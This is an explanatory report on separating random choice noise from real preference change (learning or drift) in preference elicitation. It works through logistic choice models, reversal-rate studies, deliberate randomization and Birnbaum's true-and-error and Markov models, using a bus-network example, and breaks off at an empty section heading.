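# Telling random choice noise from real preference change during a preference elicitation session

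## What a reversed answer can mean

Preference elicitation means asking a person, called the decision maker, a series of questions to build a model of what they want. A common form of question offers two options and asks which is better. When the same question comes up twice in an elicitation session, which is one continuous series of questions put to one decision maker, the second answer sometimes contradicts the first. This choice reversal may be a slip, or the decision maker may have learned something or may now want something different.

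Suppose a city official is choosing a plan for the bus network. Plan A costs 40 million euros a year and gives passengers an average trip of 40 minutes. Plan B costs 50 million euros a year and cuts the average trip to 32 minutes. At question 4 of the session, the official prefers A to B. After fourteen questions about other plans, the software shows A and B again at question 19, and the official now prefers B.

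In *MARTER*, a paper on why people's risky choices vary, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) ask whether a person who reverses an answer has changed their mind or made a random error. They also ask whether an experimenter can separately measure how much each contributes to reversals.

### Noise, learning and drift

Noise is variation in the answers that leaves the true preference unchanged. The true preference is the option the decision maker favours at that moment, apart from any error in answering. Birnbaum and Wan say errors happen when a person misreads or misremembers the information, adds it up wrongly, or presses the wrong button. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, a 2026 paper on choices between lotteries, sorts errors by whether they enter when the person values an option, perceives it, or responds. The official might misjudge what eight minutes are worth,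 read "32 minutes" as "23 minutes", or click the wrong plan. If noise explains the reversal, both answers are evidence about one fixed preference, and a learner should average them.

Learning is change that comes from new information or practice, and it makes answers steadier or moves them towards a settled preference. Between questions 4 and 19, the official may have found out that no plan on offer gets the trip below 35 minutes for less than 48 million euros, which makes B's price look fair for its speed. Or the official may have got better at weighing travel time against cost. In either case, the learner should trust the later answer more.

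Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the true preference over time, which need not move toward a stable preference. The official comes to care more about passengers' time as the session goes on, and might care less about it again an hour later. The answer to question 4 was right when the official gave it but is now out of date. The learner should therefore give answers less weight as they age, eventually including the answer to question 19.

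The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between preference changes that follow from new beliefs and changes in a person's basic evaluations. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste while caring about healthy teeth as much as ever. That resembles learning, while a change in how much the person cares about healthy teeth would resemble drift. The match is imperfect because practice can steady a person's answers without changing any belief about the options. Usage also varies among engineers. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, uses "preference drift" for any tendency to change preferences during the interaction, including changes that come from seeing what the options are. Much of that counts as learning in this report.

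All of this assumes that the person has a true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without one. They use survey researchers' term "non-attitude" for an answer someone gives only because they were asked. A person who picks A three times in four may weakly prefer A or may be reacting to wording or screen position, and a standard model of random choice does not distinguish between these explanations.

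### Utility and the logistic choice rule

To decide how much a reversal should count, a learner needs a model of how preferences turn into answers. The usual starting point gives each plan a number, its utility, and takes the plan with the higher utility to be the one that the decision maker truly prefers. In the weighted-sum form, the utility adds up the objectives (the quantities the decision maker cares about), each multiplied by a weight. For the bus plans less is better on both objectives, so the sum takes a minus sign:

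u = −(wC × cost + wT × time)

Cost is in millions of euros a year and time is in minutes. The weight on each million euros is wC, the weight on each minute is wT, and the two add up to 1. With both weights at 0.5, plan A has utility uA = −40 and plan B has uB = −41, so the official truly prefers A by a margin of 1. If wT rises to 0.6 and wC falls to 0.4, uA stays at −40 but uB becomes −39.2, so the official now prefers B by 0.8. The two plans tie at wC = 4/9, or about 0.44.

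Transport models used in practice have much the same form. EPFL (2016), a Swiss technical university, reports a model of 6,768 choices among car, train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. Each mode's utility is the sum of a constant, a weight times travel time and a weight times cost.

Campigotto objects that a weighted sum cannot represent a liking for compromise, and that satisfaction seldom rises in a straight line as an objective improves. The objection is sound, but it may matter less for prediction than one would expect. *Behavioral Issues in Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Wallenius, 2018) describes an experiment in which people made 20 pairwise choices between options with two criteria. Wallenius and his co-workers estimated weights from the first ten choices and used them to predict the other ten. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for people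 whose answers fitted a weighted sum, and 81 percent for people whose answers did not.

Utility alone would make every answer certain. The logistic choice rule adds the noise:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(uA − uB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the decision maker picks A when offered plans A and B, uA and uB are the plans' utilities, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the noise scale, a positive number that sets how strongly the answers depend on the difference in utility. A larger noise scale means less noise, despite the name. As θ approaches zero, the decision maker becomes equally likely to pick either plan. As θ grows without limit, the decision maker always picks the plan with higher utility, as the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* show.

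TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter for travel forecasters, sets out the model behind the rule. Each option's utility receives a random error, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (similar to the normal curve but skewed), and the person takes whichever option has the higher total. The variance of each error is π²/(6θ²), so doubling θ halves the typical size of an error. The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two utilities. It follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the options tie, so close comparisons produce most of the noise and also respond most to a small shift in the weights.

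| Noise scale θ | P(A over B), equal weights | P(A over B), time weight raised to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

If the answers vary only because of noise, θ and the weights stay constant. Learning raises θ or moves the weights towards stable values. Drift moves the weights, and they may keep moving.

The answers depend only on θ multiplied by the utility difference, so a learner cannot estimate θ and the overall size of the weights separately. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory sets the scale θ to 1. Here, the weights add up to 1 instead, which fixes their size and leaves θ free to vary.

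### What each mistake costs

In the middle row of the table, the official had a 27 percent chance of answering "B" at question 19 if their weights had not changed, and a 69 percent chance if the weight on time had risen to 0.6 by then. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a shift, since a shift makes it about 2.6 times as likely. If a shift of that size happens in one session out of ten, the probability that it happened in this one is still only about 22 percent.

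If the weights stayed equal but the learner mistakes noise for a change and switches its recommendation to B, the official loses 1 unit of utility. A million euros is worth half a unit, so the mistake is as bad as wasting 2 million euros a year. If the weights did change but the learner keeps recommending A, the official loses 0.8 units. At the new weight of 0.4 units per million euros, that is also equivalent to wasting 2 million euros a year.

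The totals match, but the errors persist in different ways. A learner that always follows the latest answer will be wrong after 27 percent of questions for as long as the preference stays the same, however many questions it asks. A learner that counts every answer equally does well until the preference changes, but then the old answers delay its correction. If it had collected 15 answers to the A-or-B question before the change, it would need roughly 18 more before the expected share of votes for A fell below half.

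Some methods cannot accommodate a reversed answer. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, a 2026 paper, notes that a major line of elicitation research assumes people make the same choice in identical situations and uses each answer to rule out utility functions. In the bus example, the answer at question 4 requires wC to be above 4/9 and the answer at question 19 requires it to be below 4/9, so no weight fits both. The estimation method in the experiment that Wallenius describes can still produce an estimate. It picks the weights that maximize the smallest margin by which any chosen option beats its rejected rival. From these two answers alone, it would set wC to exactly 4/9, where the plans tie, which amounts to averaging the answers.

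Machine learning experiments have found problems both with never updating and with forgetting too much. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested systems that learn which AI-written response a given user will like, and changed some users' simulated preferences partway through. Models that never updated scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for random selection. Methods that forgot everything at the same rate finished 3 to 10 points behind one that forgot selectively. A user who stops wanting short answers still wants accurate ones, and a learner that discards both preferences has to relearn the one for accuracy.

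Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of treating noise as signal in the kind of ratings that developers use to train language models. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may reflect a change in who was in the sample, as well as the removal of noisy answers.

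### Choices against prices

Economists use the term "preference reversal phenomenon" for something different, a mismatch between what people choose and what price they put on it. In the classic experiments, which Lichtenstein and Slovic began in 1971, people saw one bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but stated a higher price for the riskier one. That design doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice, and the two tasks could give different results even if each person's answers to each task never varied. The official's reversal, by contrast, involves one question and one kind of answer.

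Noise matters in both cases, however. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, re-examined 323 earlier experiments. After allowing for noisy answers and differences between people, they found that about 80 percent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences, but this test was weak. When they used richer data, with choices and valuations from the same people, and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stability in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings, although the deviations had no consistent direction. The conclusion about stability therefore depended heavily on the data and the assumed form of the noise, and the same problem arises with repeated choices.

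### Why interactive optimization expects change

Interactive multi-objective optimization is a family of methods for problems such as the bus network, where no plan is best on every objective. The software proposes a few solutions, the decision maker reacts, and the software uses the reaction to search again. Preferences are likely to change during this process. Campigotto points out that decision makers often discover "what is possible" only when they see actual solutions, and that they may then add an objective, reweigh the old ones or settle for less. They may not notice the change, so they can't be relied on to report it.

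Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius described this behaviour in 1997, drawing on practical experience and experiments with human subjects. According to Ceyhan's *ParetoChat* (2026), they saw users make mistakes, return to options they had discarded, and gradually learn preferences they did not have at the start. Users also tended to stop after a few rounds, and their starting point could affect where they ended up.

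Wallenius attributes several of these patterns to people judging options against a reference point and weighing losses more than gains. If plan A is the current proposal, moving to B means losing 10 million euros. If B is the current proposal, moving to A means losing eight minutes on every trip. The official might refuse both moves. The recorded answers would then show a reversal caused by which plan was shown as the starting point, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations.

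Ceyhan's ParetoChat is a language-model interface that turns a user's plain requests into settings for an optimizer. Ceyhan still considers many of the behavioural questions from 1997 unresolved, and one of the paper's sessions, on assigning couriers to food orders, illustrates the difficulty. The user first asked for the shortest pickup trips, then spent four requests reducing delivery delays, then asked for the least pickup delay, and finally looked for a compromise. A learner that took each request as a statement of the user's weights would find at least three changes of preference in nine requests. The user was more probably finding out how much each objective could be improved.

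## How many reversals noise alone produces

A reversal means little until one knows how often reversals would turn up if the preference never moved. Suppose the official picks plan A with probability p each time the A-or-B question comes up, and that no answer influences another. Two answers differ if the official picks A and then B, which has probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, which has the same probability. The reversal rate is therefore:

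P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p)

The reversal rate is 18 percent at p = 0.9, 32 percent at 0.8 and 48 percent at 0.6. It peaks at 50 percent when p = 0.5, where the official is equally likely to choose either option. For a fairly careful person, the reversal rate is nearly double the error rate, because a slip in either answer makes the two disagree. In the bus example, with equal weights and a noise scale of 1, p is 0.73, so the official would give two different answers 39 percent of the time without any change in preference.

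Noise alone is almost certain to produce some reversals over a whole session. If the software repeats ten questions and p is 0.8 on each, the chance of no reversal is 0.68^10, or about 2 percent, and the average session contains 3.2 reversals. Noise becomes an unlikely explanation only at around seven reversals out of ten, because it produces seven or more in only 1.6 percent of sessions.

A single reversal is weak evidence of a complete flip, as it is of a modest shift in the weights. If the official went from an 80 percent chance of picking A to an 80 percent chance of picking B, the two answers would differ 68 percent of the time, against 32 percent with no change.

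Many experiments ask each question three times and count it as inconsistent unless all three answers agree, so their published figures can't be read directly as reversal rates. When the three answers are not unanimous, exactly two of the three possible pairs differ, so the share of inconsistent questions is one and a half times the reversal rate, or 3p(1 − p). The share of people who were inconsistent at least once is much larger still, and it grows with the number of questions.

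### Rates in repeated-choice experiments

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave MBA students 12 choices between pairs of gambles and repeated one of the 12. Of the 348 students whose answers he could compare, 31.6 percent reversed their choice. He called this "distressingly close" to the 50 percent expected from pure guessing. Playing a gamble for real money made no detectable difference. The questions were hard, though, because in two of the three sets of gambles, both options in every pair had the same expected value (the average payout over many plays).

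Students reversed more often when more pairs separated the two presentations. When the repeated pair came immediately after the original, 4 of 30 students (13.3 percent) reversed, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. Camerer's counts imply a rate of about 28 percent with one to three other pairs in between, and about 35 percent with four or more. He suspected that poor memory contributed to the reversals. If people remember their last answer and copy it, immediate repeats will understate the noise.

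Camerer also let 80 students change their choice after they learned which pair they would play for money, and only two did. Asking someone to confirm a recorded answer is evidently different from asking the question again, and a learner that relies on confirmations would estimate almost no noise in its decision maker's choices.

Other experiments from the same period gave similar results. Camerer cites a reversal rate of 26.5 percent from a comparable study by Starmer and Sugden. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 pairwise questions on two occasions. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) cites both studies, among others, for its summary that rates of 15 to 30 percent are not uncommon. It also reports a 1998 experiment by Loomes and Sugden,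 in which 92 people answered 40 lottery questions twice and reversed their choices in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4 percent.

*Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) tested the assumptions that researchers use to draw conclusions about choice errors from group data. It rejected all the assumptions about how people differ from one another, so a group's average reversal rate may not apply to an individual decision maker.

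Two more recent experiments, which disagree about the cause of reversals, asked each question more than twice. Agranov and Ortoleva (*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, 2015) asked ten lottery questions three times each, with other questions in between. On the four questions they classed as hard, between 39 and 51 percent of people gave inconsistent answers, which corresponds to a reversal rate of about 30 percent. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (*Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, 2025) asked 103 people 37 lottery questions four times each. The four answers were not all the same in 18.8 percent of cases, and their tallies imply that two answers to the same question differed only 10.3 percent of the time.

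Reversals are about as common in surveys. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King estimate that about 25 percent of respondents give different answers to identical two-option questions. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026), the version they published in June 2026 draws on 59 surveys and gives a rate of roughly 23 percent within a single survey. Neither better wording nor stricter filtering of respondents reduced that rate much.

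The last column of the table gives the value of p that would produce each rate if every question were equally noisy.

| Study | Repeated questions | Reversal rate | Matching p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer | One gamble pair per person, 348 people | 31.6% | 0.80 |
| Starmer and Sugden, cited by Camerer | Gamble pairs | 26.5% | 0.84 |
| Loomes and Sugden, cited by Loomes and colleagues | 40 lottery pairs, 92 people | 18.4% | 0.90 |
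| Agranov and Ortoleva | Four hard lottery pairs, 80 people | about 30% | 0.81 |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | 37 lottery pairs, 103 people | 10.3% | 0.95 |
| Jenke and King | Two-option survey questions | about 25% | 0.85 |

Much of the threefold spread comes from which questions the researchers chose. On the six questions that Agranov and Ortoleva did not class as hard, at most 6 percent of people were inconsistent. A learner can therefore use a published average as its baseline only if its own questions are about as difficult.

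### Three accounts of where reversals fall

The 2p(1 − p) formula does not explain why p differs between questions. Under the logistic choice rule from the previous section, p depends on the difference in utility between the options, so reversals are most common when the utilities are nearly equal. Loomes and colleagues call such models "Fechner" models, after the founder of psychophysics.

Harless and Camerer (1994) used a simpler model in which every question has the same slip rate. The person knows which option is better but occasionally picks the other one, and is equally likely to do so on close and obvious questions.

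In the random preference account, people apply their weights without error, but the weights vary slightly from question to question with mood and attention. Strictly speaking, the true preference changes at every question. But if each set of weights is drawn independently from the same fixed range, the changes have no direction for a learner to follow, so in practice they are noise.

Adding two plans to the official's list in the bus network example shows how the predictions differ. Plan C costs 41 million euros and takes 41 minutes, so it is worse than A on both counts. Plan D costs 50 million and takes 36 minutes. I set each account to give the official a 73 percent chance of picking A over B, using a noise scale of 1 for the logistic rule, a slip rate of 27 percent, and a cost weight drawn evenly from between 0.38 and 0.62.

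| Comparison | Utility difference at equal weights | Logistic rule | Constant slip rate | Redrawn weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| A or C (C worse on both) | 1 | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| A or D | 3 | 9% | 39% | 0% |

The other two comparisons are needed to separate the three accounts, because all three predict the same reversal rate on the A-or-B question, however often it is repeated. The logistic rule depends only on the difference in utility, and plans B and C are equally far below A, so it predicts the same reversal rate for A-or-C as for A-or-B. With redrawn weights, the official never picks C over A, because no positive weights favour a plan that is both more expensive and slower.

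Experiments give strong evidence against a constant slip rate. The 1998 experiment by Loomes and Sugden included five questions in which one lottery dominated the other, meaning it was the better choice whatever the person's taste for risk. People picked the dominated lottery in only 13 of 920 answers. Even if each of those slips caused a reversal, the reversal rate on those questions would be under 3 percent, compared with 18.4 percent on the other questions.

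The same result is hard to explain with the logistic rule, because the lotteries in pairs where one dominated the other were mostly closer in expected value than those in the other pairs. Loomes and colleagues conclude that redrawn preferences, plus an occasional lapse of attention, fit better. To test this further, they had people value six lotteries repeatedly, sometimes as an equivalent sum of money and sometimes as an equivalent chance of winning 120 euros. If noise attaches to each lottery, the lotteries with the most variable money values should also have the most variable probability values. If preferences vary in their tolerance for risk, the order should reverse between the two tasks. They report that the results cast serious doubt on the Fechner models.

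Closeness still matters when the weights are redrawn, because reversals concentrate on questions where modest changes in the weights would alter the answer, and those are often the close ones. The logistic rule's problem with dominated options may matter little in interactive optimization, where the software usually leaves out any plan that another plan beats on every objective.

### Strength of preference

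Researchers call the link between closeness and inconsistency a strength-of-preference effect. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes an early demonstration by Mosteller and Nogee in 1951. People could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize of 5 cents or more. Each person faced each version up to 14 times over several weeks. One man never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents. In between, his acceptance rate rose steadily from 7 to 93 percent. By the formula, his answers would reverse about 13 percent of the time at either end of that range and up to half the time in the middle.

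Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the effect using separate answers to measure closeness and inconsistency. They estimated each person's attitude to risk from 20 questions asked only once, then used that estimate to calculate how far apart in utility the two lotteries were in each of the 37 repeated questions. People answered more consistently when the lotteries were further apart, with a correlation of 0.71 across the questions. The exception was a question in which one lottery dominated the other. The two were very close in utility, but only 4 of the 103 people answered inconsistently.

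Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found a much weaker relationship with difficulty. Their 109 students answered each of ten lottery questions four times, with other questions mixed in. The four answers differed in 38.4 percent of cases on hard questions and 34.3 percent on easy ones. They argue that people switch when striking features conflict, such as a high chance of winning nothing and a high chance of the top prize. But the two lotteries in an easy question never differed in expected value by more than 5 units, on a scale where the top prize was 30, and in one easy question their expected values were equal. The study is therefore a poor test of whether people become consistent when one option is far better.

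### Deliberate randomization

Agranov and Ortoleva proposed that people often reverse their choices on purpose, whereas all of the accounts above treat reversals as unintended. After 80 students had answered the spaced repeats, the experimenters told them that questions would be repeated, then asked seven of the questions again, each three times in a row. Forgetting could hardly explain a reversal under these conditions, and a change of mood within seconds seems unlikely. Yet 71 percent of the students gave inconsistent answers at least once, compared with 90 percent on the spaced repeats.

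If everyone were equally noisy and the questions were independent, the rates on the four hard questions would lead about 91 percent of people to be inconsistent at least once, so the 90 percent is less remarkable than it sounds. For the repeats in a row, the same calculation gives 88 percent, but only 70 percent were actually inconsistent on a hard question. Inconsistency in that part was concentrated in certain people, as would be expected if only some had a habit of splitting their answers.

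Other evidence from the experiment also suggests that the students' inconsistency was deliberate. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about the time it takes to move the mouse, so they seem to have settled on a plan at the start. About 29 percent paid a small fee at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them. Of those who had been inconsistent in this part, 79 percent said afterwards that they had done it deliberately, 12 percent said they had changed their minds, and nobody called it a mistake. One wrote of wanting "to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options".

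Such splitting can be rational for someone who is unsure how to value risk. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen answer, so dividing the answers between two lotteries amounts to holding a mixture of them. In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss, the person has several utility functions and judges each option by the function that gives it the lowest rating. If each lottery rates poorly under a different function, a mixture may rate tolerably under all of them. The official has less reason to hedge this way, because the city will build one bus network and the answers only help choose it.

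People also give inconsistent answers to questions that don't involve lotteries. In two shorter experiments, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same question three times in a row. Of 47 people choosing between payments on different dates, 34 percent gave inconsistent answers. So did 42 percent of 57 people choosing how to divide money among themselves and two others.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious, but dispute that this explains ordinary reversals on spaced questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility could not account for the pattern once they separated hard questions from easy ones. But the expected values of the two lotteries differed by at least 15 tokens in every easy question and by at most 7.25 in every hard one. Separating the questions this way therefore already captured most of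 the variation in how close the lotteries were in value, leaving little for differences in expected utility to explain.

In their own experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues followed the repeated questions with a direct offer. For each pair of lotteries, people could choose one outright or have a draw decide, with odds of 1 to 3, even, or 3 to 1. People chose a draw in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If they had reversed their earlier answers to create the same mixture, those four answers should have split in the same proportions as the draw, but they did so in only 15 percent of those cases. An exact match is a demanding standard, but even someone who gave each answer at random with the chosen odds would have met it about 40 percent of the time. In 61 percent of the cases where people chose a draw, all four earlier answers had been the same.

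Another experiment offered 221 people a coin toss alongside the two lotteries. They took it 12 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it cost something, although their answers to the same questions without a coin were inconsistent in 32 percent of cases. About 90 percent noticed that questions were repeating. Of those, 84 percent said they had tried to be consistent, and only ten people described hedging. If many people try to match their earlier answers, noticeable repeats may hide noise more often than they cause deliberate switching.

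Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* goes further and attributes most explicit choices of a mixture to noisy choice too, with only a small share reflecting a real taste for mixing. *Choice in experiential learning* (Ashby, Konstantinidis and Yechiam, 2017) found a closer match between behaviour and intention. People chose among options 100 times, seeing the payoff after each choice, and then allocated another 100 choices in advance. Those who were still varying their choices at the end of the first stage spread their allocation 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the others. In a second study, people who were less confident about which option was best varied their choices more. Reversals of that kind reflect doubt, so they would help show how close the options seem to the person.

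### What response times and mouse movements add

*Beyond Noise* looks for signs of deliberate switching in how people answer. Inconsistency on hard questions fell from 38.4 percent with spaced repeats to 27.1 percent with repeats in a row, and on easy questions from 34.3 to 20.4 percent. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention and consider the remaining inconsistency largely deliberate. But part of the drop occurred because they asked each question four times in the spaced part and only three times in the other. With the same p throughout, removing one repeat would by itself lower the hard-question figure from 38.4 percent to about 30 percent.

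In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment while recording the path of the mouse. A path that bends towards the rejected option suggests that the person felt torn. Adamo and Coricelli measured the bend as the area between the path and a straight line. Inconsistency was again widespread, appearing in 84 percent of people when the repeats were spaced out and 65 percent when they came in a row. Response times fell with repetition in both cases. The bend stayed the same across spaced repeats but dropped sharply after the first answer when the repeats came in a row. It predicted inconsistency better than response time did.

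Adamo and Coricelli conclude that people plan their mixture in advance when repeats come in a row, and that on spaced repeats they balance their answers by offsetting earlier choices with later ones. The evidence for planning is fairly direct, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that familiarity with the lotteries would also speed up later answers. The evidence for balancing is weaker because it assumes that noise would make the bend vary from one repeat to the next. A steady average could equally mean that people found the question just as hard each time.

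Their data also contain more slips than earlier experiments did. On spaced repeats, 24 percent of people were inconsistent on at least one question with a dominated lottery, compared with 6 percent in the original experiment. A slip rate of only about 3 percent per answer would produce the 24 percent figure if three such questions came up three times each, as they did in the original.

Balancing changes the baseline because the answers are no longer independent. Someone who deliberately splits three answers two to one produces a reversal rate of 67 percent, and someone who alternates reverses on every consecutive repeat. Independent noise around a fixed preference cannot raise the expected rate above 50 percent, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. If well over half of a large set of replicates reverse, the decision maker either is balancing answers on purpose or has changed preference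 between repeats.

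## Measuring the error rate by asking the same question twice

A reversal rate below 50 percent could come from noise alone, or from less noise combined with some real changes of preference. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, separates noise from real change by asking each question twice within a few minutes. He treats any disagreement between those two answers as error. He can then work out how much of the disagreement over longer periods is not due to error.

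### The true-and-error model

The model began with Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments on choices and prices. The researchers needed to know how often people's choices would disagree with their prices through random error alone. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, recounts that Lichtenstein worked out the basic concepts from "common sense". Later researchers simplified the model by giving every question the same error rate, an assumption that experiments have since contradicted. In 2004 Birnbaum added replicates, or repeats of the same question, which make it possible to estimate a separate error rate for each question.

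Suppose an experimenter splits a long series of questions into blocks and asks the official to choose between plans A and B twice in each block, with other questions in between. The official truly prefers A in a share p of the blocks and B in the rest. (In the previous section, p was instead the chance of answering "A".) Each answer contradicts the true preference with probability e, the error rate. The assumptions are that the true preference stays the same throughout a block and that errors in the two answers are independent.

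The official can answer "A" twice in two ways. If they prefer A in that block, they must make no errors, which has probability (1 − e)². If they prefer B, they must make two errors, which has probability e². To answer "A" and then "B", they must make exactly one error, whichever plan they prefer. That has probability e(1 − e) in both kinds of block, so it does not depend on p.

| Answers in a block | Probability | Blocks out of 100 if p = 0.7 and e = 0.1 | Blocks out of 100 if answers are independent and 66% are "A" |
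|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² | 57 | 44 |
| A, then B | e(1 − e) | 9 | 22 |
| B, then A | e(1 − e) | 9 | 22 |
| B, then B | pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)² | 25 | 12 |

Adding the two middle rows gives the reversal rate within a block:

P(reversal within a block) = 2e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 0.1 it is 18 percent, however often the official changes preference between blocks. An experimenter can run the calculation backwards. If r is the observed reversal rate and a is the overall share of "A" answers, then:

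e = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

p = (a − e)/(1 − 2e)

In the example, r is 0.18 and a is 0.66, which gives back e = 0.1 and p = 0.7. The equation for e has a second solution, 0.9, which Birnbaum excludes by assuming that people err less than half the time.

### What the choice share hides

The last column of the table describes an official who also answers "A" 66 percent of the time, but whose two answers in each block are independent. Only the replicates distinguish this official, who would reverse in 45 percent of blocks, from the one who reverses in 18 percent. The official with the 45 percent rate might always prefer A and make errors in 34 percent of their answers, in which case a learner should average all their answers. The official with the 18 percent rate makes far fewer errors but prefers B in three blocks out of ten, so a learner should try to find out which plan they currently prefer.

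Asking the same question twice does not always reveal why the answer changed. The 45 percent reversal rate would also arise if the official never made an error but drew a new preference at every question, as in the previous section's account of redrawn weights.

The model can still be tested, because it requires "A, then B" to be as common as "B, then A". Birnbaum gives a made-up example in which a person answers A and then B in 25 blocks out of 100, but B and then A in only 5. Independent errors at a constant rate would rarely produce such a large imbalance, but it would arise if the person tended to move from A to B during a block.

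Measuring errors this way also avoids deriving them from utility. The logistic choice rule is a special case of the true-and-error model, with one fixed ranking and an error rate that depends on how far apart the options are. As the previous section showed, such a rule works poorly when two options are close in utility but one is plainly better. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome, but would always take Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone.

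However, the method needs a lot of data. With 18 reversals in 100 blocks, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.16. A real elicitation session might provide something closer to ten replicates. With two reversals among those ten, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to the rate expected from pure guessing.

Experimenters often deal with this by collecting one block from each of many people. The equations stay the same, but p becomes the share of people who prefer A. That gives an average error rate, which a learner could use as a starting point for a new decision maker. This average may fit an individual badly, because some people make more errors than others (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007).

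### Holding the preference still

The calculation is valid only if the true preference does not change between the two replicates. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, participants completed 30 blocks of 26 questions in at most two hours, so a block took four minutes or less on average. Few people's priorities change in four minutes, though there is evidence that choices among snacks change within an hour.

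Learning can be faster than that. The official could change their mind within seconds of discovering what the other plans cost. Questions 4 and 19 would fit within one of Birnbaum's blocks, so his model would classify the official's reversal as an error by assumption, without evidence about that reversal.

If preferences do change within blocks, the estimated error rate will be too high. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1, but the official's preference flips between the two replicates in one block out of ten. The reversal rate rises from 18 to 24 percent, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.14. If flips from A to B are as common as flips from B to A, the two kinds of reversal stay equally common, so testing the model on a single question would not detect the problem. Using several questions together helps detect it. Birnbaum reports that in simulations he ran with Quan, statistical tests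 correctly rejected the model when simulated people changed preferences within blocks.

Putting the replicates closer together would leave less time for preferences to change, but would also make the first answer easier to remember and copy. Birnbaum mixes the two replicates among other questions and swaps the positions of the options on the screen. Anyone who always presses the same button will therefore contradict themselves on every repeated question, so the experimenter can easily spot them.

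### Letting preferences move between blocks

The basic model allows the true preference to differ between blocks but doesn't use their order. In another of Birnbaum's made-up examples, a person answers "A" both times in each of the first eight blocks and "B" both times in each of the next twelve. Shuffling the blocks would erase this clear switch from A to B but leave the estimates of p and e unchanged.

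Birnbaum and Wan's MARTER model adds the order. It is a Markov model, which means that the chance of each preference in the next block depends only on the preference in the current one. Suppose that an official who prefers A has a 3 percent chance of preferring B in the next block, and an official who prefers B has a 7 percent chance of going back to A. In the long run they prefer A in 70 percent of blocks, as before. If the error rate is still 0.1, the chance that two answers differ grows with the distance between them:

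| Distance between the two answers | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Same block | 18% |
| 1 block apart | 21% |
| 5 blocks apart | 29% |
| 20 blocks apart | 42% |
| Very far apart | 45% |

The last figure equals the reversal rate for independent answers because the official's preference in one block barely predicts their preference in a very distant one.

Birnbaum also describes how such movement could come from gradual changes in a person's weights. Applied to the bus network, his rule would be:

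next cost weight = s × current cost weight + (1 − s) × random draw

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how stable the weight is. At s = 1 the weight never changes, and at s = 0 it is redrawn at random in every block. With a current cost weight of 0.5, an s of 0.8 and a random draw of 0.2, the next weight is 0.44. That is just under the tie point of 4/9 (about 0.444), so the official now prefers B to A. They still prefer A to plan D from the previous section, because that preference would change only if the cost weight fell below about 0.29.

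Gradual preference change therefore tends to change the answers to close questions first. In Birnbaum's example with three gambles, a steady shift in how a person weighs probabilities takes them through four rankings, and only one of the three pairwise preferences changes at each step. There is no reason to expect random errors to follow such a sequence.

### Birnbaum's 2021 experiment

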